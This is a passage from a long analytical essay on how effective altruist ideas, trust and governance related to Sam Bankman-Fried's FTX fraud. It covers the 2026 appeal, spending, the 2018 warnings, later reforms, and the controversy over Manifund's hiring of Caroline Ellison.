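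On 12 June, three Second Circuit judges upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction (*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026). He had complained that Kaplan stopped him from telling the jury that his investments were sound and customers would get their money back. The judges replied that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money", however strongly he believed he might return it (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). The verdict therefore leaves open what he was hoping to achieve.

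Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court in September to take his case. The government had until 16 November to respond, and in late October the court had set no date for a decision, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon. The crypto critic Molly White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he asked for a pardon after completion of sentence, which would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early. She adds that Trump has sounded reluctant.

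Most customers have nominally been repaid. EconoTimes reports that payments total 105% of approved claims for the main groups of customers. The bankruptcy court valued those claims at November 2022 prices, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000, so customers who had held bitcoin missed a very large rise. Part of the money came from a $500 million stake in Anthropic, bought in 2022, which the administrators sold two years later for about $1.3 billion. The repayments depended on administrators taking over the company and on the market recovering, and by then many customers had sold their claims at a steep discount. Even someone who judges acts only by results therefore has reason to doubt that the gamble succeeded.

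### What Bankman-Fried thought of moral rules

Ellison gave the most direct evidence about Bankman-Fried's ethics. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. She said he believed the only moral rule that mattered was to do "whatever would maximize utility". Over time, she said, this made her more willing to lie and steal. She said that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders.

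Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to say that an older colleague had worn down her conscience. But her account fits what Bankman-Fried wrote before he was in any trouble. On his student blog in 2012, he called himself an *act* utilitarian, someone who judges each act by its own results and gives rules no authority of their own. Hare, Yudkowsky and MacAskill had all warned against putting this view into practice. Prosecutors also didn't need her remarks about philosophy, since they only had to prove that he lied to get people's money.

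The messages Bankman-Fried sent to Kelsey Piper are harder to interpret. Piper, a Vox journalist with long-standing ties to EA, wrote to him on Twitter a few days after the bankruptcy and published the exchange. That summer he had told her that people shouldn't do unethical things to raise money for good causes, since nobody would want to do philanthropy with a tobacco company. Now he said this was "not true, not really". She remarked that he had been good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it as a game with winners and losers. He said he'd had to be, and described the "dumb game we woke westerners play" of saying the right things to be liked. When she asked whether the ethics was mostly a front, he said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it.

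Many readers took this as a confession that his altruism was fake. If they were right, the case for blaming the fraud on EA is weaker, because he can't have acted on ideas he never believed. However, Piper had been asking whether good ends justify bad means. On a narrower reading, he disowned his talk of moral limits but may have kept the goal of doing as much good as possible, which is close to what Ellison described. Bankman-Fried later said he had been talking about corporate image-making, which fits either reading and is what one would expect him to say.

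At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, told Kaplan that his client made decisions not with malice in his heart but "with math in his head". Kaplan agreed that Bankman-Fried had been calculating, but thought this made his conduct worse. He recalled Ellison's testimony about the coin toss with the world at stake, and described a man who weighed the gains of a crime against the chance of being caught. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew it was criminal and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

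Kaplan's remarks support the idea that Bankman-Fried calculated, but not that he did so for humanity's benefit. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had posed as a friend of regulation because he wanted political power and influence. Prosecutors wrote of "unmatched greed and hubris" in their sentencing memorandum.

### What he spent it on

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. Its staff hoped to give away at least $100 million in the first year and possibly ten times that, and by September they had committed around $160 million. Its AI safety grants included $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety and $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building AI research tools. After FTX collapsed, the Alignment Research Center returned its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

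The fund was a small part of what Bankman-Fried's companies spent. These approximate figures come from trial evidence, bankruptcy filings and the fund's own reports:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sponsorship and celebrity endorsements (including future payments) | $1.1 billion |
| Stake in a bitcoin-mining company | $1.1 billion |
| Stake in Anthropic | $500 million |
| Property in the Bahamas | $250 million |
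| Future Fund grants and investments | $160 million |
| Political donations | over $100 million |

Bankman-Fried spent about seven dollars on stadium naming rights and television stars for every dollar he put toward the future of humanity, which is some evidence against the idea that he was stealing for that cause. Singh, who had come to FTX through effective altruism, testified that the spending on stadiums and celebrities embarrassed him because it wasn't what he thought they were building the company for.

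The table is weaker evidence against an altruistic motive than it looks. Someone who plans to give away a fortune later has a reason to spend on advertising and investments now, to make the fortune bigger. Some of the political money also went to longtermist aims. A group that Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon and campaigned on preventing pandemics. People who want power for themselves and people who want it to help the world may spend money in much the same way, and they may not know which motive is their own.

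The dates are stronger evidence. Alameda had its secret privilege more than two years before the Future Fund existed. In June 2022, when Ellison says the largest sums moved, lenders wanted their money back and Alameda couldn't pay. That pressure is enough to explain why its owner took FTX customers' money then, without appealing to longtermist beliefs.

### Did he betray EA or follow it?

MacAskill took the first view in a statement he posted on 12 November 2022, the day after the bankruptcy. He wasn't yet sure what had happened, but wrote that if Bankman-Fried and others had deceived people and misused their money, they "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He pointed to the movement's earlier warnings about integrity and concluded that Bankman-Fried must have thought he was above them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had posted *We must be very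 clear* two days before. He believed that people at FTX cared about the future of humanity as he did, and wrote that if anyone had asked him years earlier whether to commit fraud to send billions of dollars to effective causes, he would have said no without hesitation.

This is right about what the movement had published, which included several prominent warnings. A defender can fairly ask what else a movement should do about a member who ignores its written principles.

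But Bankman-Fried could have broken EA's rules and still been influenced by its ideas. A person can break a movement's rules because he takes its goal more seriously than its rules, and according to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had considered the usual utilitarian case for such rules and found it unconvincing. Hubinger partly concedes this in his post, since he would not need to tell people so urgently that fraud *in the service of* effective altruism is unacceptable if the idea could never occur to an effective altruist.

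MacAskill's statement was also less of a flat denial than people remember. He had known that some people worried about the misuse of EA ideas but had thought these worries rather speculative, and he wrote, "I was probably wrong."

Other people put more of the blame on the ideas. That month, the journalist Sigal Samuel titled a Vox article *Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried*. The best argument for this side has two parts. The first is that EA told a young man who was already a utilitarian to get as rich as possible, and surrounded him with admirers who shared his goal. The second is that Ellison, who was not naturally reckless, described how a moral theory gradually made it easier to do what, by her own account, she knew was wrong.

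Caroline Ellison's testimony is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets, but it concerns utilitarianism, and nothing she said about lying depended on how many people might live in the far future. Bankman-Fried had held utilitarian views since his teens, before MacAskill talked to him over lunch about earning to give. The utilitarianism that led to the harm may therefore have come from his reading and upbringing as much as from effective altruism. Longtermism adds much larger potential benefits to weigh against the harm of an action, but no witness described him using it to justify taking deposits.

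### Bad accounting

*Going Infinite* (2023), Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, makes him look more like a careless eccentric than a schemer. Lewis, who had spent months with him, said in a television interview that FTX was not a Ponzi scheme but "a great real business" that might have survived if customers hadn't rushed to withdraw their money.

The book describes how Alameda lost track of about $4 million in the cryptocurrency Ripple in early 2018, which horrified Bankman-Fried's colleagues. He thought there was an 80% chance that it would turn up, so he proposed counting 80% of it as theirs. One colleague answered that if it never came back, nobody would think this had been reasonable. The Ripple did turn up, at another exchange. Here expected-value reasoning led to bad bookkeeping without any wish to do harm.

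Bankman-Fried has told a similar story about the larger sum. He wrote to Piper that customers had wired billions of dollars to Alameda, that everyone had more or less forgotten about the account recording it, and that he had thought Alameda had enough to cover what it owed. He still describes the collapse as "a run on the bank". A run can ruin a healthy bank because banks lend out deposits, as their customers know. FTX had promised to keep its customers' deposits, and if it had done so, it could have paid everyone at once.

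Carelessness doesn't explain the concealment. Writing code that exempts one trader from the rules and then telling the public that no such exemption exists is deliberate, and choosing among seven balance sheets is unlikely to be an accident. Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had been involved in various transactions, but White reports that the appeal court also noted it was undisputed that the lawyers had never heard the full facts on any of the topics Kaplan excluded. Lewis's book came out on the day jury selection began, before any of Bankman-Fried's friends had testified.

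MacAskill came to hold a subtler version of this view. In a forum post and two podcast interviews in April 2024, he doubted that the fraud had been a careful calculation for the greater good. He thought the plan was too foolish for that, and hubris and self-deception seemed to him a better explanation. He had been reading *Why They Do It* (2016) by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who got to know nearly fifty convicted executives, including Bernie Madoff. Few of them had weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes. They mostly went along with what felt normal at the time, and their victims were too distant to trouble them.

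This conclusion fits much of the evidence. The plan was foolish even by the standard of maximizing expected value, because a scandal would harm the causes Bankman-Fried supported. The conclusion is also a comfortable one for MacAskill because it reflects better on his ideas than the alternative would, though that doesn't make it false.

This explanation's weakness is that it treats calculation and self-deception as alternatives, whereas Yudkowsky's warning about noble excuses was that they go together. People can deceive themselves through a bad calculation, because they rarely check one that gives the answer they hoped for. Unlike Soltes's executives, Bankman-Fried had a philosophy under which rules against fraud were optional, so what felt normal to him may have been different.

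### Had he not been an effective altruist

Bankman-Fried was thinking about working for animal welfare until MacAskill suggested earning money to give away instead, so without EA he might never have gone into finance. In that sense EA helped cause FTX, but so did his education in mathematics. The more important question is whether, once he was running his crypto companies, he would have behaved differently without longtermist beliefs.

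Other financial frauds, at firms whose leaders were not known for worrying about human extinction, suggest that Bankman-Fried might have done much the same without longtermist beliefs. MF Global, an American futures broker run by a former governor of New Jersey, collapsed in 2011 with about $1.6 billion of customers' money missing, after using it to support its own trades. Those customers also got their money back eventually, and nobody went to prison. A year later Russell Wasendorf, who owned another futures broker, confessed to stealing from customers for nearly two decades and forging bank statements to hide it. He wrote in a note that he had faced a choice between closing the business and cheating, and that "my ego was too big to admit failure". The crash that brought down FTX also exposed fraud at Celsius, a crypto lender whose founder, Alex Mashinsky, is serving 12 years in prison.

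The American criminologist Donald Cressey described the pattern in *Other People's Money* (1953), after interviewing more than a hundred prisoners who had abused positions of financial trust. They had a money problem they felt unable to share, saw a way to solve it in secret, and had a justification that let them keep thinking of themselves as honest. Very often, they told themselves they were only borrowing the money. Cressey insisted that the justification came before the theft and helped make it possible.

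Bankman-Fried's case fits each part of Cressey's account even without longtermism. He had lenders to pay and a back door into customer deposits, and he has maintained ever since that the money was a loan Alameda could repay. He was still denying that he had done anything criminal in a prison interview with Fox Business, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* (Li, 2026), and he has never publicly admitted guilt and argued that the fraud was for the best. There is therefore little public evidence that he used his beliefs to excuse the fraud afterwards. Ellison's testimony supports the view that he had the excuse beforehand, as Cressey would expect.

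All this shows that people can commit such a fraud without EA, but EA may still have made a difference here. It most plausibly did so earlier, by contributing to the size of the shortfall.

Bankman-Fried argued in public, including on the podcast of the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours in April 2022, that altruists should take risks that would be mad for anyone else. Most rich people have a reason to be careful, because a second billion dollars would add little to their enjoyment of life. But he said an altruist's second billion would do nearly as much good as the first, because the world's problems are so big.

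In a hypothetical gamble, someone with $10 billion has an even chance of ending up with $21 billion or $100 million. The average result is $10.55 billion, so a risk-neutral altruist would take it. A selfish person who gains the same amount of happiness from each doubling of wealth would refuse, because to them the gamble is worth only as much as a certain $1.45 billion.

That changes if the losing side of the gamble also costs customers $8 billion. Counting their losses, the average result is:

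0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 8) = 6.55

This is well below the $10 billion the altruist started with, so even someone indifferent to risk should refuse. But an altruist may value a customer's dollar less than a dollar for charity. If they think a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 100 times as much good as a dollar in a crypto trader's account, the customers' $8 billion counts as only $80 million. The average then rises to $10.51 billion, and the gamble looks right again.

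Nobody has shown that Bankman-Fried made this calculation, and it leaves out the harm a scandal would do to the cause. But it shows how a belief in vast stakes could make the harm to other people seem small, even to someone who never consciously decides to rob anyone. Testimony at the trial gives the first step some support. Ellison testified that in late 2021 Bankman-Fried wanted to put another $3 billion into investments. She worked out that if the market fell and lenders called in their loans, Alameda would be unable to repay them without customers' money. He went ahead anyway, and within a year the market had fallen and lenders had called in their loans.

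Bankman-Fried's argument for risk-taking was mistaken even on its own terms. The first few million dollars given to a small field pay for the best projects, and later millions go to weaker ones. He was one of two very large donors to longtermist work, so his giving should have had diminishing returns, and losing all of it would have hurt the field more than doubling it would have helped.

### Who trusted him because of it

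People's belief in Sam Bankman-Fried's goodness helped him start Alameda. Its first employees were mostly effective altruists, and so were important early lenders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main donors to AI safety, lent it cryptocurrency worth roughly $100 million, according to Semafor. A 25-year-old with three years' experience on a trading desk probably couldn't have borrowed that much from people who didn't share his aims. Nobody has suggested that these lenders knew of a fraud. Many of the early staff left in 2018 after quarrelling with him over how he ran the company, and some warned others in EA about him.

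Bankman-Fried understood the value of looking unworldly. Ellison testified that he swapped a company luxury car for a Toyota Corolla because he thought it was better for his image, and that he believed his wild hair had earned him bigger bonuses. Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) describes him as EA's former "poster child", who openly cited EA as his reason for going into crypto and had vowed to give away most of his wealth. People ought to ask what stops anyone holding their money from keeping it, and a vow like that gives them an answer.

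MacAskill also vouched for Bankman-Fried. In March 2022 he texted Elon Musk, who was thinking of buying Twitter, to suggest that Bankman-Fried might put in some money. When Musk asked if he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. MacAskill was using Bankman-Fried's longtermism as a character reference, which it can't really be. Musk took no money from Bankman-Fried.

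It's much less likely that ordinary customers chose FTX for moral reasons. They were mostly traders outside the United States who liked its products and low fees, and FTX won over the general public with a Super Bowl advertisement and stars such as Tom Brady and Larry David. Venture capitalists were hoping to get rich. Sequoia Capital, which invested more than $200 million and lost it all, published an adoring profile that dwelt on Sam Bankman-Fried's altruism, but according to the profile, the partners were thrilled by his vision of an app that could do anything with money. Customers would have deposited most of the money anyway, out of greed and because FTX was fashionable.

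The trust Bankman-Fried won through altruism mattered most in 2017 and 2018, when a few people's money and labour got Alameda started. It also mattered inside the company, which Singh and Ellison had each joined partly out of shared ideals. When Singh discovered the size of the shortfall in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, he confronted Bankman-Fried on a balcony but stayed on. He testified that he feared his leaving would bring the company down. He may have stayed out of loyalty to the mission or to friends, or out of fear, and he probably could not have said how much each contributed.

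### Learning too much from one case

Within days of the bankruptcy, a pseudonymous EA Forum writer warned against overcorrection in *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* (2022). The writer feared that the movement would conclude that ambition had been a mistake or that nobody should earn money in order to give it away, and that hostile critics would use the scandal to discredit ideas they had always disliked. Many people earn to give as programmers or doctors without stealing from anyone, and if they stopped, charities would lose money without making depositors any safer.

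This is a sensible point about earning to give. A rule against taking well-paid jobs wouldn't have stopped Wasendorf or Mashinsky. Some critics also reached their conclusion before the facts were known, though they had more evidence by the time of the trial.

The warning is less convincing about ambition. Trying to do a great deal of good is harmless enough, but Bankman-Fried also believed that an altruist should welcome risks that other people avoid, and he had explained this belief to approving interviewers from the movement months before FTX collapsed. Effective altruists could reject that belief without giving less. They would mainly have to accept that a person who holds other people's savings should not be risk-neutral with them, whatever he plans to do with the gains.

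## Did trust in the community's own goodness hide its failures?

Trust among effective altruists probably made it easier to discount early warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried. There were other reasons to discount them, and nobody has shown which mattered most. By 2019 several leaders had heard that he was dishonest and careless with money. Nobody told them he was stealing from FTX's customers, because FTX didn't exist when the first warnings came. The movement has since changed some of its institutions. In September 2026 a small charity hired Caroline Ellison, which tested whether the movement's habits had changed too.

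### The warnings of 2018

Bankman-Fried started Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run CEA. In the spring of 2018, she and other senior colleagues tried to force him out. They failed, and she left along with about half the staff. Time reported this in March 2023, based on documents from the period and interviews with seven people.

According to Time, the colleagues had written a document in which they accused Bankman-Fried of dismissing calls for better accounting, misreporting figures and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," and they didn't trust him to meet investors alone.

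Time reported that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the most influential people in EA: MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a trustee of CEA. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer Time's detailed questions while an inquiry was under way. The public account of what the three leaders heard therefore comes mostly from people who had fallen out with Bankman-Fried, and it isn't clear how much of the document's detail reached the leaders.

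One person told Time that in 2019 CEA looked into its ties with Alameda, and that MacAskill was involved. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board that year, and CEA didn't explain why. In 2022 Beckstead was running the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill was advising it.

Some of Time's sources said that leaders had treated the quarrel as one person's word against another's, or as the usual squabbling at a start-up. That view was defensible in 2018. The people complaining had just lost a fight for control, and some of them later started a rival trading firm. The missing Ripple that had alarmed them turned up. Alameda then prospered, which made its critics look too cautious.

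But the leaders didn't need to decide who was right. Suppose that one founder in a hundred commits a large fraud, and that senior colleagues accuse half of the future fraudsters of dishonesty beforehand, but only a tenth of the honest founders. These numbers are invented. After such an accusation, the chance that the founder is a future fraudster is:

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.048

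A chance of about 5% that someone is a thief is high enough to justify asking for audited accounts before making that person the public face of a movement, even though it is much too low to justify an accusation. Longtermists were unusually well placed to see this, since they often argue that people should prepare for disasters far less likely than that.

The episode only partly matches Janis's description of groupthink. As with Senator Fulbright's speech against the Bay of Pigs, people objected and those in charge moved on. But nobody has published a message in which a leader reasons that Bankman-Fried must be honest because he was an effective altruist. The closest is MacAskill's text to Elon Musk, in which he recommended Bankman-Fried by citing his devotion to the long-term future.

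Another possible explanation is that people hoped for Bankman-Fried's money. He had no billions to give in 2018, so trust in a fellow member may explain more of what happened then. Hope of money is a much better explanation for 2021 and 2022, when he was one of the richest people under thirty in the world and nobody in charge seems to have gone back to the old complaints.

### What the Mintz inquiry left open

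After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures, then CEA's parent charity, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that any of its staff, project leaders or trustees had known of the fraud.

The charity's trustees probably didn't know about the shortfall at FTX. Even Singh, the company's engineering chief, said he learned how large it was only in September 2022. Bankman-Fried had good reason to hide it from the trustees, and they had nothing to gain from keeping the secret that would have been worth the risk.

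Mintz answered a narrow question, however. A trustee might have known that former colleagues had called Bankman-Fried a liar and still have known nothing about customers' deposits. The finding also covered only Effective Ventures, so it doesn't show what people at Open Philanthropy had heard. Effective Ventures published only a summary of the report, so outsiders can't see how Mintz assessed the 2018 warnings.

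Mintz's finding is good evidence that the leaders were not complicit in the fraud, but it is not evidence against their having trusted Bankman-Fried too much to ask questions. If they had, they would still have known nothing about the fraud, and an investigator would have found the same thing.

Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm, made a similar complaint on the EA Forum in 2024. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown little interest in investigation or reform. She wanted an external inquiry with public findings. Kagan had been on the board during the crisis, so she was better informed than most critics, but she didn't say which leaders she meant.

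### Criticism of how the movement was run

Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford who had worked at Bostrom's institute there, wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, January 2023) that effective altruists didn't need to foresee the fraud to prepare for it. A movement so dependent on a few rich donors and admired leaders, she argued, should have expected one of them to let it down eventually and built institutions that could withstand it. She thought effective altruists had trusted clever individuals when they needed checks on what those individuals could do. She had suggested reforms to MacAskill in early 2022, before the fraud was exposed.

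About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a longer critique in the same month. They had written most of its 20,000 words before FTX collapsed, which protects it from the hindsight problem that Aldag and Fuller found in studies of groupthink.

These writers repeated the complaint that the movement takes small criticisms well but deep ones badly, especially when they concern powerful members. A good example is an entry in the movement's 2022 criticism contest that warned of the conflicts of interest that come with money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won no prize. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and its writer eventually deleted it.

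This is some of the best evidence that the movement's self-criticism did not extend to its main benefactor. Most contest entries win nothing, so the evidence would be stronger if we knew why the judges passed this one over.

The writers mainly blamed money for people's silence. A few funders, whose staff knew one another socially, paid for most work on existential risk, so someone with a fundamental objection had good reason to keep it private. This is a serious fault in a movement that wants to find the truth, but keeping quiet to protect a grant is different from the groupthink Janis described.

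They also complained that members were too alike. They described the typical effective altruist, whom they called Sam, as a white man in his twenties or thirties from a comfortable Western family, with a degree in a subject like mathematics or philosophy. A more varied membership wouldn't necessarily have found the hole in Alameda's accounts, but a few members with twenty years of auditing experience might have asked to see them.

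*Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that one board could influence organisations that many people took to be independent, because Effective Ventures ran CEA, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the donation platform Giving What We Can and several other projects. The author had to correct significant errors that readers pointed out, but thought the argument survived. Beckstead's position shows why the shared board mattered, since he was a trustee of the parent charity while he ran a fund that gave money to its projects.

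Tyler Cowen, who had put the double-or-nothing game to Bankman-Fried, remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. He doubted that such people could predict far more complex and distant dangers to humanity.

Defenders reply that professional investors missed the fraud too. Temasek, which invests for the government of Singapore, spent about eight months examining FTX before investing, and lost $275 million. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lost $95 million. A philosopher advising on grants could hardly have been expected to do better than people whose job was to study the company. This is a good answer to Cowen, because failing to detect a fraud is weak evidence of how well anyone can judge the risks of engineered viruses or advanced AI.

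The fact that investors were fooled too is a weaker answer to the complaint about the 2018 warnings. Investors were judging a stranger's business, whereas EA's leaders knew people who had worked with Sam Bankman-Fried and walked out. Investors also expect some of their bets to fail. Temasek's loss was 0.09% of its portfolio, but effective altruists had tied much of their reputation to one man. Even so, Temasek did not treat being fooled like everyone else as a full excuse. It reviewed the investment and, though it found no misconduct, cut the pay of the team and senior managers responsible.

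### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures agreed to repay $26.8 million to the FTX estate, as Batycka reported in *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation*. That was everything its British and American arms had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, put the British arm's payment at about $4.2 million in a report quoted in *habryka's quick takes* on the EA Forum. Much of the American payment related to money for CEA and for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $2.5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, the summer programme for teenagers.

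It also decided to make each of its projects a separate organisation with its own board. CEA was the last to leave. In an exchange in *All of Austin's Comments + Replies*, Austin Chen, who runs the small charity Manifund, asked why CEA needed to leave when no other projects remained. Oscar Howie of CEA answered that the old structure was needlessly complicated and required two chief executives, one in Britain and one in the United States. The separation wasn't complete, because CEA was taking the grantmaker EA Funds with it.

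Effective Ventures also began to vet large donors more carefully. This is sensible, but Bankman-Fried would probably have passed a check of public records in 2021, when he had famous investors and no convictions. The people vetting him would have needed to hear from Alameda's former staff and to have the authority to refuse his money.

Zachary Robinson, who led Effective Ventures' American arm through the crisis and now runs CEA, published his lessons in October 2024. He thought that Effective Ventures and many other EA organisations had gone too far in choosing people who shared their values over people with relevant expertise. He acknowledged that shared values still matter more in some jobs, but said it is hard to know in advance which ones.

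This reform is the most promising, because it addresses the assumption that a colleague who means well will also do the job well, but it is also the hardest to carry out. When someone suggested that CEA hire an experienced specialist to repair EA's image, Robinson said that few people had that experience and also shared and understood EA's values. That may be a fair requirement for a job explaining those values to the public, but every manager can find a reason to make the same exception for their own hires.

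Separate boards do little to reduce dependence on a few funders. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to work on the long-term future and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. The article argues that much of the money supports a small, privileged circle of people who attend one another's conferences and hold one another's fellowships.

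Robinson seemed to say the opposite in the AFP report that eNCA published, saying that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years. Both may be right, since he was talking about the whole movement and Jacobin about its largest funder. For anyone who works on AI safety, though, the largest funder's budget matters more, and ten independent charities that rely on that funder may all be reluctant to offend it.

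The reforms also didn't settle who is responsible when someone raises an alarm. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP in the article eNCA republished that it is a good thing EA has no leader. Kagan had asked for more clarity about who, if anyone, leads it. A movement without a leader is harder for one bad person to capture, but three influential people can also receive a warning about a prominent member without any of them being responsible for acting on it.

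### CEA's apology

CEA has since apologised publicly for its own failure in handling sexual harassment. In autumn 2024 a staff member gave human resources a document that complained about a colleague and included inappropriate material about that colleague. Several people at CEA evaluated the complaints without recognising that the material was itself harmful. CEA opened an investigation only in August 2025, after the person affected approached its legal team.

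Robinson wrote that CEA had made substantial mistakes and that he was among those responsible. It had focused on following a standard complaints process, which left the person harmed to argue their own case. CEA started training its staff and hired a new human resources manager, but Robinson thought it would be naive to expect ordinary training to solve the problem.

By CEA's own account, staff were trying to keep a complaint confidential and avoid any appearance of retaliation, as employers are supposed to do, and they lost sight of the person the document was about. On this account, excessive trust wasn't the main cause, since nobody seems to have reasoned that CEA was too good an organisation for such a thing to happen there. Legal restrictions limited what Robinson could reveal, so outsiders can't rule out a less innocent explanation. Still, the account gives reason to doubt that more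 formal procedures will be enough to correct a movement that once relied too much on trust.

### Ellison at Manifund

Manifund, Chen's charity, matches donors with projects in AI safety and other EA causes. Chen revealed on 11 September 2026 that Ellison had been working there for two months (*Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Chen and Carol, 2026). She had begun a trial on 13 July, six months after her release, and gone full-time on 10 August. Until the announcement, Manifund's users and readers knew her only as "Carol".

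Chen apologised for this "minor deception" and admitted that it had compromised Manifund's commitment to transparency. He still thought the deception had been right, because people with famous names often work under pseudonyms. Ellison explained that she hadn't wanted a public announcement when she might lose the job a month later. That is a reasonable wish, but it explains only the trial period, and she kept using the pseudonym for another month after the job became permanent.

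He gave several reasons for hiring her. He thought the world's problems were too urgent to leave "a pair of capable hands" idle. AI companies were warning that their systems might soon improve themselves, people were dying of poverty and disease, and billions of animals were suffering. She had already built a tool that found wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. He also believed in redemption, and pointed out that she had admitted her faults, helped FTX's creditors and served her sentence.

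Other reasons were personal. Chen liked Ellison's writing and had invited her to a festival he organised because he wanted to meet her. He had worked with her and found her kind, humble and anxious to do right. He also felt "a keen debt" to the FTX Future Fund, which had given his prediction-market company its early funding and paid for the conference where he met his wife.

Many readers were appalled. Cate Hall commented that the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other EA organisations as well as Manifund. Another reader noted that most of Chen's reasons had little to do with the job, and asked whether he had advertised it or considered anyone else. Chen answered that his debt to the Future Fund explained only why he had been willing to consider someone others would have rejected at once. He said he had hired her after interviewing her and seeing her work.

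When Chen hired Caroline Ellison, who had helped to defraud FTX's creditors, the FTX estate was also suing Manifund to recover money for them. Piancey (2026) explained in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that the Future Fund had given Chen's company $500,000 in 2022 for the charity programme that became Manifund. The estate sued in 2024 and later raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. Chen said that most of the grant had already gone to charities, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, and that he had offered to return what was left.

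Chen's opinion of FTX was unusual even among effective altruists. *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*, an earlier podcast episode, reports him as saying that people had unwisely demonised Bankman-Fried, who should be "freed and put back to work". In his announcement, Chen wrote that FTX had done wrong but that he still admired many aspects of it.

Robinson replied in a long public statement. He believed in second chances, and had once helped run a grant programme for criminal justice reform. But he thought that people who had harmed a community must earn back its trust, and that Ellison had not had time to do so before taking a job with influence over money and philanthropy. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule anyone out of a finance role at CEA, whatever the effect on its reputation. One of his lessons from the FTX crisis was that the community "extended trust too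 easily and too fast", and he feared that Manifund was repeating the mistake.

CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events, such as a recruiting stall, for the foreseeable future. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) called the fallout catastrophic and quoted Chen's admission that "this might be lights out for Manifund". Chen told Robinson that CEA's actions were "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its staff's lives harder.

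The dispute was never fully resolved. Chen considered donating a large sum of his own money to help settle the lawsuit, if that would let Ellison work for Manifund with the community's approval, and he set up a poll to ask what people thought. He worried that most of them would refuse to deal with Manifund even if it returned everything. The charity had about $400,000 of its own to spend, enough for three to six months. It was still planning events for late November, and on 23 November Jacobin still described Ellison as a recent recruit to the charity's administrative staff.

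### Old habit or correction?

Chen's decision shows the old habit fairly clearly. He cited Ellison's kindness and concern for the world as reasons to trust her with a charity's systems, much as others had once cited Bankman-Fried's altruism. He also appealed to huge, urgent problems to justify a risk that fell partly on other people. He didn't tell Manifund's donors and users about her, so they had no chance to decide whether to deal with her.

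The word "minor" also made the deception seem less serious. The pseudonym may have cost nobody any money, but honesty about who is looking after the accounts matters more than usual when that person has been to prison for lying about accounts. It was also not the only misleading thing Chen had done. When a forum member brought up a pledge he had made in connection with Ellison's blogging, Chen said it was "kind of a joke, and a bit of misdirection" and that they had never intended her to take the money. Elsewhere, Chen has urged the AI safety movement to become "dramatically more transparent to the public".

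There is a decent case for hiring Ellison. She pleaded guilty, testified at length and went to prison, which is more than most people do to make amends. If nobody may employ her in work she is good at, her punishment never ends. Chen disclosed the hire himself, and he invited donors to inspect Manifund's finances, its source code and every change Ellison had made to it. Bankman-Fried never allowed anything like that. A reader could accept all this and still think she should have started under her own name, in a job that didn't involve other people's money.

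The decision was also much less collective than the one Janis described. Chen wrote that before Ellison arrived, the "people behind Manifund" had been "just me", and Robinson called the hire a unilateral decision by the two of them. Chen trusted his own judgement of character, and nobody at Manifund seems to have been in a position to overrule him. When a critic compared the hire with his earlier invitation to the political writer Richard Hanania, to whom many people had also objected, Chen said he felt somewhat vindicated about that invitation.

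But the response was very different from 2018, when the complaints had gone privately to a few leaders and most members never heard them. This time people objected within hours, in public and often under their own names. The head of the movement's main community organisation took their side and imposed a penalty.

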